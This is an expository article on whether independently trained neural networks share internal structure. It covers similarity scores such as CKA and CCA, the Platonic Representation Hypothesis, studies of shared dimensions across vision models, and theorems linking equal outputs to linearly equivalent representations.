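# Do independently trained neural networks share internal structure? Linear features, nonlinear features and the limits of similarity scores

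## What it means for two trained networks to share structure, and how it is scored

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the results and passes on a simple function of the total. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them step by step until the outputs come close to the desired answers. Training the same design on the same data from different random starting weights produces a network with different final weights that usually does the job about as well. Researchers who study representational similarity investigate how much two such networks have in common internally.

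Networks with nearly equal accuracy can still differ internally. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starts, and their accuracies ranged only from 58.65% to 58.84%. Some units in one network had near-perfect counterparts in another, while others had none. Small groups of units tended to represent the same information collectively, even where the individual units divided it differently.

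Neuroscientists who compare networks with brains, and engineers who study how networks work internally, often work with only a few trained copies. If training produces the same internal structure every time, what they find in one copy should hold for others. If only part of the structure recurs, whether a finding holds for other copies depends on which part it describes.

### Representations and features

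A *run* is one training of a network from its own random starting weights (its *seed*). The *representation* of an input at a given layer is the pattern of activity it produces across the layer's units. Recording the p units of one layer on n inputs gives a table X with n rows and p columns. Row i is the representation of input i, and column j holds unit j's responses to all the inputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representational similarity score as a rule that turns two such tables, X and Y, made from the same inputs, into a single number. Row i must represent the same input in both tables, but the columns don't have to correspond, and most scores allow the two networks to have different numbers of units. The score depends on the inputs used, so other inputs may give a different number.

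Much of the evidence comes from the *penultimate layer*, the last one before the output. A network that answers yes-or-no questions computes its answer from this layer using only a weighted sum and a threshold.

A *feature* is a property of the input. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) define it in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* as the result of applying some function f to the input, such as whether a sentence contains the word "cake" or whether it is grammatical. They generally train the network to report the features they study.

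A *linear feature* is one that can be computed by comparing a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. The simplest example is the value of a single input bit, which takes a weight of one on that bit and zero on all the others. A *nonlinear feature* cannot be computed this way. The smallest example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. To see why XOR is nonlinear, suppose weights a and b and a threshold t computed it, giving true whenever the weighted sum exceeds t. XOR is false for 00, where the sum is zero, so t is at least zero. It is true for 10 and 01, so a and b each exceed t. But then a + b exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the result for 11 is also true, when it should be false.

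*Parity* extends XOR to more than two bits and is 1 when the number of ones is odd. Lampinen and his co-authors use 32-bit inputs. Their standard easy feature is one bit, A, and their standard hard feature is the parity of four others, (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2. The remaining bits are noise that the network must learn to ignore. If the four bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, someone who knows three of them still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity.

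"Nonlinear" here describes how the feature depends on the input. In the penultimate layer of a network that has learned both tasks, a weighted sum can read out parity, just as it can bit A, because the earlier layers have already done the nonlinear computation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that the network's last step is the same kind of linear classification for the easy feature and the hard one.

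*Variance explained* is the usual measure of how strongly a feature figures in a representation. Write φ(I) for the activity pattern that input I produces, after subtracting the average pattern over all inputs. One fits a linear regression that predicts φ(I) from the feature's value f(I), with fitted coefficients W, and then computes

R² = 1 − (average of ‖W·f(I) − φ(I)‖²) / (average of ‖φ(I)‖²)

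on inputs that played no part in the fit. The regression runs from the feature to the activity, which is the reverse of decoding the feature from the activity, and the two can come apart. Take a layer of two units, one of which sits at +3 or −3 according to bit A while the other sits at +1 or −1 according to an unrelated bit B. The variances are 9 and 1, so A explains 90% of the total and B explains 10%. Yet anyone can read either bit off the layer without a single error.

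### Six meanings of "the same structure"

Two tables from separate runs never agree number for number, so a claim that the networks share structure must specify which differences to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues formalize this by choosing a group of transformations and calling two representations equivalent when some member of the group turns one into the other. A suitable score is then *invariant* to that group, meaning that applying any of its transformations doesn't change the score. The literature uses six standards, some explicit and some only implied, that range roughly from strict to loose.

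One standard for shared structure is that the two networks have the same units up to reordering. The order of a layer's units is arbitrary, because swapping two of them, along with the weights attached to them, doesn't change what the network computes. This standard allows for differences only in that order, so every unit in the first network must have a counterpart in the second.

Two networks are the same up to rotation if rotating or reflecting one network's activity reproduces the other's. Each input is a point in a space with one axis for each unit, and rotating or reflecting all the points together changes the units' activity but preserves the distances and angles between inputs. Two networks that match in this sense treat the same inputs as similar, and to the same degree, but spread the information over their units differently. This comparison ignores the role of individual units,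 which matters when the axes have meaning. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Researchers commonly ignore uniform scaling too, which multiplies all activity by one constant.

Two representations are *linearly equivalent* if an invertible linear map, with a shift if needed, turns one into the other. Such a map can stretch the cloud along one direction and shrink it along another. The argument for ignoring this is that the next layer's weights can compensate. If that layer multiplies the activity X by weights W, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged for every invertible A. Linearly equivalent representations let a weighted sum read out the same information, but they can differ in how much variance lies along each direction. A feature that dominates one network's activity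 may therefore be barely visible in the other's.

These three standards are nested, because every reordering is a rotation or reflection, and all rotations and reflections are invertible linear maps. The remaining standards do not fit into this nesting as neatly.

Two networks can share *nearest neighbours*, meaning that each input has the same closest inputs in both. Gently bending one network's cloud of activation vectors can preserve these neighbours even though no linear map can undo the bend, while a strong linear stretch can change them. So neither neighbour agreement nor linear equivalence implies the other. Neighbour agreement ignores long-range structure, such as which clusters of inputs lie near each other.

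Two representations carry *the same information* when any invertible map, however complicated, connects them. The corresponding statistic is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) reject it for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, because some networks are invertible throughout, so the input can be reconstructed from any layer. In those networks, the mutual information between any two layers equals the full information content of the input, and the raw pixels count as the same as the final representation. Mutual information ignores the format of the information, which is most of what a network contributes. For example, two bits already determine their XOR, but a network has to compute it before a weighted sum can read it out.

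Two networks share an algorithm if they take the same intermediate steps in the same order, regardless of how activity is laid out across their units. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Two networks that give identical answers agree at the first level but may differ at the second. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann give the example of XOR, which can be computed by checking that at least one bit is on and that not both are, or by checking whether only the first bit is on or only the second is. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues note that how independent the levels are has been disputed since Marr. Comparing tables of activity from one layer of each network gives only indirect evidence about the algorithm. A later section describes more direct tests, including stitching, which feeds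 the output of one network's early layers into another's late layers.

Much of the disagreement about whether networks converge comes from people applying different standards on this list. A score of 0.9 may be excellent evidence that two networks are similar up to rotation in the directions of greatest variance, yet give almost no evidence about whether they use the same algorithm.

### How linear CKA works

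Centered kernel alignment (CKA) has become the most common way to score the comparison. Its linear form takes three steps.

The first is to build a table of similarities between inputs for each network. Each entry is the dot product of the network's activity patterns for two inputs. In matrix notation, the table is K = XXᵀ for one network and L = YYᵀ for the other. Both tables are n by n, whatever the widths of the two layers, and list the inputs in the same order, so they can be compared without matching units between the networks.

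Centering K and L then removes the average activity that all inputs share, which would otherwise make every pair look alike. The centered matrices are K̃ = HKH and L̃ = HLH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. This has the same effect as subtracting each unit's mean from its activity before building the table.

Finally, one reads each centered table as a long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

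CKA(X, Y) = tr(K̃L̃) / √( tr(K̃K̃) · tr(L̃L̃) )

The trace tr(K̃L̃) is the sum of the products of matching entries. Up to a constant it is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a general measure of statistical dependence, and dividing by the square root puts the score between 0 and 1. When the columns of X and Y already have mean zero, the formula simplifies to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

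where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of all squared entries. The entries of YᵀX are, apart from a constant, the covariances between each unit of one network and each unit of the other. Comparing the networks input by input therefore comes to the same thing as adding up squared covariances between their units, an identity on which Kornblith and colleagues build their whole treatment.

CKA depends on the relative scale of a network's units, as a small example shows. The inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Network P has one unit, which encodes the first bit. Network Q has two units, one for each bit, and all three units have the same variance. CKA between P and Q is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. Tripling the activity of Q's unit for the first bit raises CKA to 0.99, while tripling the unit for the second bit instead lowers it to 0.11. The three versions of Q are linearly equivalent, and in each version, weighted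 sums of the units recover both bits perfectly.

Kornblith and colleagues explain this behaviour with an expansion of the formula. One can split any centered table X into *principal directions*, which are mutually perpendicular directions in the space of units, ordered by how much of the variation lies along them. Direction i has an amount of variance λᵢ (strictly, n times the variance) and a unit-length list uᵢ that records where each input falls along it. Write μⱼ and vⱼ for the same quantities in the second network. Then

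CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is the squared overlap of two directions, which equals 1 when they order and space the inputs identically and 0 when they are uncorrelated. Each pair of directions contributes its squared overlap times the product of its two variances. If one direction has ten times the variance of another in both networks, agreement along it counts a hundred times as much.

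Rotating the units doesn't change any product between inputs, so K and the score stay the same. Uniform scaling multiplies K by a constant, which cancels in the cosine. A general linear map changes how variance is distributed among the directions, which changes the score, as it did for network Q.

The name CKA covers more than this one formula. A *kernel* is a rule for measuring the similarity of two inputs, and the sum of products is the simplest. A popular alternative, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, makes similarity fall with distance at a rate the user sets. There are also several estimators of HSIC, some of which correct for a bias that grows serious when a layer has more units than there are inputs (the discussion of chance levels covers how much this inflates reported similarity). Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly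 Evolving Field*, examined the code that accompanied five published papers and needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA. They then ran the versions on synthetic data, which consisted of tables of 40 inputs and 20 units and increasingly noisy copies of them. Scores for the same pair of tables varied widely, and no simple rescaling converted one version into another, so two papers that each report a CKA of 0.8 may have measured different things.

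### The other scores

Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. It starts from a table of dissimilarities. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic type as a square, symmetric table with one row and one column for each stimulus. The diagonal cells are zero, and every other cell holds a number for how different the activity patterns for two stimuli are. RSA then correlates one system's table with another's. The review *Representational geometry* explains why this is useful in brain research. Comparing activity directly would require a map from one animal's neurons to another's, or to a model's units, and comparing tables does not. CKA works on the same idea, but it uses inner products instead of distances and a cosine instead of a correlation.

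Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in one network and a weighted sum of the units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until no dimensions remain. The score is the mean of these correlations, or of their squares. In the notation above, the mean of the squares is Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p, where p is the width of the narrower layer. The sum is the numerator of CKA without the variances. For networks P and Q, CCA gives the maximum score of 1 in all three versions.

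Two refinements of CCA partly take variance into account. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first drops the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the total, and then runs CCA on those that remain. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) averages all the correlations, giving more weight to those whose directions account for more of the original activity.

*Procrustes distance* is the gap that remains after rotating one cloud of points as close as possible to the other, so zero means a perfect match. *Linear regression* predicts the activity of each unit in one network from all the units in the other, and the score is the share of variance explained. This score depends on the direction of prediction. The units of a large network may predict those of a small one well while the reverse prediction fails.

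*Mutual nearest neighbours* compares, for each input, the list of the k inputs whose representations are closest to it in one network with the same list for the other network. In the version given by Klabunde and colleagues, the number of inputs on both lists is divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share five inputs, the value for that input is 5/15, or a third, and the score is the average over all inputs. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term differently, for a pair of points from two sets, each of which is among the closest to the other. This second definition requires distances between points in different sets, whereas comparing lists requires distances only within each network.

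The table lists the transformations that leave each score unchanged, following Kornblith and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues. It assumes centered activity for scores that require it.

| Score | What it compares | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Tables of similarities between inputs | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
| RSA | Tables of distances between inputs | Unchanged with Euclidean distance, not with correlation distance | Unchanged if a correlation compares the tables | Changes with the usual distances |
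| CCA | Best-correlated weighted sums of units | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| SVCCA | The same, without low-variance directions | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged only if the same directions survive the cut |
| PWCCA | The same, weighted by relevance to the activity | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |
| Procrustes distance | Gap after the best rotation | Unchanged | Changes, unless one first fixes the overall size | Changes |
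| Linear regression | Variance in one network predicted from the other | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged for the predicting network only |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Lists of closest inputs | Unchanged with cosine similarity | Unchanged | Changes |

### How CKA displaced canonical correlation

For a couple of years, researchers largely relied on methods based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA in 2017, argued that a score should be invariant to invertible linear maps because the next layer could always reverse one. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) took the same view in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. CCA seemed especially apt to them because a network typically applies a linear map and a shift to activity before using it further. Kornblith and colleagues summarize the earlier work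 as suggesting little similarity between the intermediate layers of networks trained from different random starts.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (2019) criticizes scores that are invariant to all invertible linear maps. One of its objections is a theorem. Suppose a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the activity patterns for those inputs are linearly independent. Then some invertible linear map carries these patterns to any other set of the same number of independent patterns. A score that is invariant to all such maps must therefore give every such layer the same value, and cannot distinguish a trained layer from noise. The condition is easy to meet. A convolutional layer, the standard type for images, applies each of its detectors at every position, so a layer with 16 detectors has 16,384 units for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. That is more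 than the 10,000 images in the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

The other objection is that linear changes to the data can affect training. In the simplest networks, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most. Rotating the data does not affect this learning, provided the starting weights favour no direction. Kornblith and colleagues also showed that the largest principal directions of separately trained networks resemble each other, and they took this as a sign that variance carries information a score should keep. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) raises a related doubt, since batch normalization, a common operation that rescales activity inside a network, is an invertible linear map yet changes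 how the network behaves.

CKA seems to have won people over because of a test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both were at the same depth. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. Linear CKA found the right layer in 99.3% of cases, and linear regression did so in 45.4%. Using the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation, CCA scored 1.4% and 10.6% respectively, and SVCCA scored 9.9% and 15.1%. PWCCA scored 11.1%. They also tried a range of cut-offs for SVCCA, but none revealed the order of the layers.

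The gap is very large, but the test shows less than its reputation suggests. A score passes if it ranks the layer at the same depth above the other eight. The two matched layers can still differ a good deal in content, as long as the others differ more. The test also assumes that corresponding layers should resemble each other, so it is useful for choosing between scores but provides only weak evidence that networks converge.

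The result also did not carry over to every architecture. In the paper's appendix, Kornblith and colleagues repeat the test with ten Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which they trained to translate English into German. Every score passed, but linear CKA often did worse than other scores. The outcome depended on where in each of the 12 sublayers they recorded the activity. After the attention or feed-forward operation, CCA with mean squares identified 95.3% of the sublayers and linear CKA 86.0%; at the end of the sublayer, the figures were 95.2% and 73.6%. Linear CKA did better than CCA at one of the four recording points, directly after a rescaling step that by construction does not affect CCA. CKA with an RBF kernel of medium width did best at three of the four. The evidence against the canonical methods therefore comes from convolutional networks and is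 not strong for Transformers.

The field adopted CKA nonetheless. In a 2025 survey, Lu and colleagues count it among the most widely used measures for comparing networks across architectures and training settings, and say that researchers often prefer it because it is robust and easy to interpret. Under CKA, networks whose middle layers had looked unrelated by earlier scores showed a clear correspondence. Kornblith and colleagues reported that wider networks resemble each other more, with CKA approaching 1 as width grows, and that early layers reach this level at smaller widths than late ones. Networks they trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred classes, had similar early layers, and neither looked much like an untrained network.

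They also examined which directions the two networks shared. For each principal direction of one network, they checked whether the other network's table of similarities acted on it in the same way. It did only for the directions of largest variance, and the shared part had far fewer dimensions than the layer had units. In the penultimate layer, which had 64 units, the two runs agreed on about ten directions, matching the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

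## The view that capable networks converge on the same structure

The two classifiers agreed on only about ten of 64 directions, but they were small networks with a narrow task. Many researchers expect networks to have more in common as they grow and take on more tasks, even when their designs and training data differ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of this view. It was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which argues for a thesis as well as reporting results.

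### The hypothesis and its proposed causes

Huh and colleagues conjecture that as networks grow and train on more data and more tasks, their representations approach a common endpoint. They take this endpoint to be a statistical model of the world, roughly an account of which events occur and which occur together. Their reasoning is that photographs and captions are both partial records of real events, like the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which come from objects the prisoners cannot see. A network trained on photographs and a network trained on text therefore learn from traces of the same events. This conjecture goes further than the "Anna Karenina scenario", a name that Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2021 for the possibility that all well-performing networks represent the world alike, because networks could share a representation that reflects their common design more than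 the world.

Huh and colleagues use "shared representation" to mean shared similarities between inputs. They describe each network by its table of dot products, which CKA also uses. If two networks had identical tables, their representations would be the same up to rotation.

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. One is that networks are being trained on more tasks. Every training example and objective rules out some representations, so fewer representations suit a hundred tasks than suit ten. They relate this to the contravariance principle, the claim that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They also count language modelling as many tasks in one, since predicting the next word may depend on grammar in one sentence and arithmetic in another.

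Capacity is another proposed reason for convergence. If one representation is best for the training objective, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks of different design may settle on different approximations. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to get close to the optimum, and hence to each other. The argument assumes that such an optimum exists and, for networks with different objectives, that the objectives have similar optima.

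Extra capacity could also make networks less alike, because a large network can fit the same data in many more ways, some of them needlessly complicated. Huh and colleagues propose that a bias towards simplicity counteracts this. Training tends to find simple fits even when nothing in the objective rewards them, and common additions to the objective, such as a penalty on large weights, also favor simple fits. They hypothesize that this bias strengthens as networks grow, so that large networks reach only a narrow range of the available solutions.

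They back the hypothesis with a mathematical argument about an idealized world. In this world, discrete events follow one another, and each type of sensor records every event without loss, so different events always produce different observations. A *contrastive* learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It makes this judgment from the dot product of the two representations. If the world is smooth enough, the best solution satisfies

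f(x) · f(x′) = log [ P(x, x′) / ( P(x) P(x′) ) ] + c

where P(x, x′) is the probability that observations x and x′ occur near each other and c is a constant. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* of the two observations, which is positive when they occur together more often than chance would predict. Since the sensors lose nothing, photographs of two events occur together exactly as often as captions of the same two events. The image network and the text network therefore arrive at the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. Centering removes the constant, and the two representations then match up to rotation.

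Colour is a real case that comes close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from how often colours appear near each other in CIFAR-10 photographs, and others from language models trained only on text. Both kinds roughly matched the arrangement of colours in human perception.

Real photographs and captions lose information, an objection that Huh and colleagues discuss. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description captures the experience of watching a total solar eclipse. For such cases, they suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the inputs' shared information and each model's capacity limit how far the representations can agree. As a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed image captions to various lengths. The longer and more detailed the caption, the better its representation in language models agreed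 with the image's representation in vision models.

### The original evidence from vision and language

Huh and colleagues measured agreement by mutual nearest neighbours, using lists of ten. They divided the number of shared inputs by ten, so two lists that share five inputs score 0.5. The same lists would score a third in Klabunde and colleagues' version.

They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. They rated each model's competence by how many of 19 other classification tasks a linear readout of its representation could solve, counting a task as solved if the readout reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while those of weak models varied. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks, each trained on a different dataset, and many of those datasets consisted of synthetic images. Some of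 the variety among the weak models may therefore come from their training data rather than their lack of competence.

The comparison between vision and language models is more striking because they received different kinds of input. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, then checked whether images with similar representations had captions with similar representations. They did not know which layers would correspond, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model predicted text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Similarity was higher for CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, and fell after CLIP was trained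 further on image classification alone.

The highest score was about 0.16, which means that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the 1,023 other items would share about 0.1, for a score near 0.01. The agreement is therefore considerable compared with random lists, but small compared with a perfect match. However, picking the best of many layer pairs raises the score that chance alone can produce. A 2026 recalculation of this evidence, covered under the correction for chance, tests how much of the trend remains. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences that still need explaining.

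The choice of similarity score also affects what kind of convergence the evidence supports. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first used CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. The paper objects that CKA requires agreement on every pair of inputs, including how far apart an orange and Bill Gates should be, which may not matter much. It then tested a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both networks, and varied how many neighbours qualified. With all 1,024 inputs included, which makes the score ordinary CKA, the trend was inconclusive, but it became clearer as the neighbourhood shrank. The evidence therefore supports agreement about which inputs lie closest together, a looser standard than the match up to rotation in the paper's mathematical argument.

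Language models that agreed more closely with the vision model DINOv2 also scored higher on a test of common sense and a test of school mathematics. Huh and colleagues read this as a sign that convergence goes along with real improvement. They do not expect all systems to converge, because one built for a narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with a general model of the world.

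Newer language models have since put the trend in doubt. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable language models still agree better with vision models, provided the captions are clean and informative. In these tests, agreement between vision and language models could exceed that of models trained to connect the two, but it stayed well below agreement between models of the same modality.

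*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a match that comes closer to the rotation standard and also involves how models use their representations. For each word, its method finds the direction in a layer's activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps a language model's directions onto a vision model's. The experimenters also rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to a model that describes images. This changed which object the second model reported, but only in the part of the image where they had added the direction. This intervention is better evidence of shared structure than a correlation between tables, though it covers only directions tied to words or classes that a model can output.

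### Which structure 162 vision models share

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) split each model's representation into parts and scored how often each part recurred in other models. They did this because an overall similarity score does not identify what the networks have in common. They recorded penultimate-layer activations from 162 vision models on 22,248 images, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object. The models included convolutional networks and transformers, trained on many tasks and datasets.

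For each model, they used an RBF kernel to build a table S of similarities between images, then approximated it as S ≈ WWᵀ, where W has one row for each image, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a *dimension*, a list of how strongly each image expresses some property, such as being an animal or being red. To compare two models, they paired each dimension of one with a dimension of the other, choosing the pairs to maximize the total squared cosine between partners. The *universality* of a dimension is its squared cosine with its partner, averaged over all the other models. Lists without negative entries always overlap somewhat by chance, so Mahner and colleagues estimated this overlap by shuffling the order of the images and corrected for it. After the correction, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means that every other model has the same dimension.

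Scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Independent runs of the same model agreed at a median of 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached about 64% of the realistic maximum. Most models had both highly universal and highly specific dimensions. The ranking of models stayed largely the same when Mahner and colleagues switched to photographs of objects in cluttered scenes, and when they left out whole families of models.

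The shared dimensions were mostly about the kinds of objects in the images. Raters looked at the 64 images that most strongly expressed a dimension and judged whether the images shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They found no interpretable pattern in 78% of low-universality dimensions, compared with 4% of high-universality dimensions, and 80% of the high-universality dimensions involved a shared concept. Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). One would expect these results if networks and brains both pick up structure in the visual world.

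Two other results fit the Platonic hypothesis less well. A model's average universality had almost no correlation with its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test (−0.04), or with its number of parameters (0.08). Huh and colleagues predict more agreement among larger and more capable models, but this pattern did not appear in this much larger collection of models. The two studies use different scores and measures of competence, so the conflict is not decisive. Model-specific dimensions also contributed about as much as universal ones to a model's own table of similarities, so even a better measurement would need to account for them.

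Networks of similar design might agree before they learn anything, so untrained networks are an essential comparison. Mahner and colleagues report that untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all had universality scores near the floor. The dimensions that trained models share therefore do not simply come from the images or the architecture. But these scores measure universality relative to a set of trained networks. A low score shows that an untrained network lacks the dimensions trained networks share, but untrained networks could still agree closely with one another.

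*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a CKA of 0.864 for randomly initialized models and 0.612 for trained ones. It attributes part of the apparent convergence to similar architecture and concludes that training makes these models less alike. A high CKA between two trained networks is therefore weak evidence that they learned similar structure, unless we also know how the same networks score untrained.

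### When equal outputs force equivalent representations

All of this evidence is a matter of degree, but there is an exact theorem for a large family of networks. If two of these networks produce identical outputs, their final representations are linearly equivalent. Lu and colleagues credit Roeder and colleagues (2021) with a proof for a broad class of classifiers and language models. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) give a unified version of the theorem and examine how far it extends.

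The theorem concerns networks that score each possible output with a dot product. The network turns an input x into a final representation f(x) with M numbers. It also has a vector g(y), of the same length, for every output y, which may be a class of object or a *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model predicts next. The probability of an output is

p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(z) )

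where the sum runs over all possible outputs z. Most classifiers and language models have this form.

The *diversity condition* requires the network's outputs and inputs each to use all M dimensions. There must be M + 1 outputs, y₀ to y_M, for which the M differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. There must also be M + 1 inputs, x₀ to x_M, for which the M differences f(xᵢ) − f(x₀) are linearly independent. By the theorem, if one network satisfies this condition and a second network with the same M gives every output the same probability as the first on every input, then f(x) = A f′(x), where f′ is the second network's representation and A is an invertible matrix.

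The proof compares outputs in pairs. Taking the logarithm of the probabilities of yᵢ and y₀ and subtracting one from the other cancels the sum, which leaves

log p(yᵢ | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · ( g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) )

The left-hand side is the same for both networks, so the right-hand side must be too. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the M differences for the first network, and L′ the matching matrix for the second. The M equations can then be written together as Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). The columns of L are independent, so L has an inverse, and f(x) = A f′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. A is also invertible, by the condition on inputs. It maps differences between the second network's representations to the corresponding differences in the first, and M of those are independent, so A must have rank M.

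Informally, each ratio of two probabilities measures the representation along one direction. M independent measurements are enough to reconstruct all M numbers in the representation, up to the choice of coordinates.

With fewer outputs, there are too few measurements to fix the whole representation. Language models normally have enough. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and Nielsen and colleagues put the size of its representation in the thousands. A classifier with ten classes and a final layer of 64 units has too few. Its ten output vectors have at most nine independent differences, so the probabilities fix at most nine directions of activity. Activity along the other 55 doesn't affect the probabilities, and two networks with identical outputs could differ there in any way. The limit of nine is close to the roughly ten directions shared by the networks in Kornblith and colleagues' study, though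 that study didn't test the theorem. If a network chooses between two answers, the probabilities fix only one direction, however wide the final layer is.

Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only linear equivalence, so two such networks would have a perfect CCA score but could still have a low CKA score.

### Whether nearly equal outputs are enough

Separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem's practical value depends on what happens when the probabilities are only close. Nielsen and colleagues measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. They proved that two networks can have an arbitrarily small divergence while their representations remain far from linearly equivalent.

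Their construction is easiest to picture with M = 2. The output vectors g(y) are spokes of equal length pointing out from a centre, and the inputs of each class form a cluster around their own spoke. A second network has the same spokes but assigns them to the classes in a different order, and each cluster moves with its spoke. Both networks choose the same class for every input, but clusters that are neighbours in one may lie on opposite sides in the other, and for some reorderings no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. If all the spokes get longer while the clusters stay where they are, each network gives its chosen class a probability closer to 1, and the KL divergence between the networks approaches zero. In a simulated pair, lengthening the spokes from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the representations never rose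 above 0.001.

The proof of the exact theorem shows why this can happen. It relies on ratios between probabilities, including those of very unlikely outputs. For a picture of a truck, one network may assign "ship" a thousand times the probability of "horse", while another has the ratio reversed. If both give "truck" a probability of nearly 1, this difference adds very little to the KL divergence, which weights each output by its probability. The usual training loss has the same weakness when every example has a single correct label. Two networks can therefore come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss and still have very different representations.

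Nielsen and colleagues looked for this effect in practice by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the final layer. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. Their output probabilities were not close either, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The experiment shows that equally good networks can differ internally through a reordering like the one in the proof, but it does not show that trained networks with nearly identical outputs can have different representations. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also forces the clusters into a ring, where their order matters more than it would in a wide layer.

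Nielsen and colleagues restored a guarantee by using a stricter measure of closeness. Their distance compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so unlikely outputs count as well, and they proved that a small distance limits how dissimilar the final representations can be. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for this limit to be informative. The researchers also trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, on an artificial task with points in a plane, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. Wider networks were closer by the new distance, had more similar representations and varied less from run to run. This supports the capacity argument of Huh and colleagues, though only on a toy problem.

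Both the exact theorem and the approximate guarantee apply only to the final representation f(x) and the output vectors. Nielsen and colleagues describe the corresponding question for earlier layers as an open problem. This limitation matters most for nonlinear features such as parity. The theorem may ensure that the final layers of two networks represent the answer in linearly equivalent forms. But the earlier layers compute that answer, and they can combine the bits differently in each network and still produce the same f(x).

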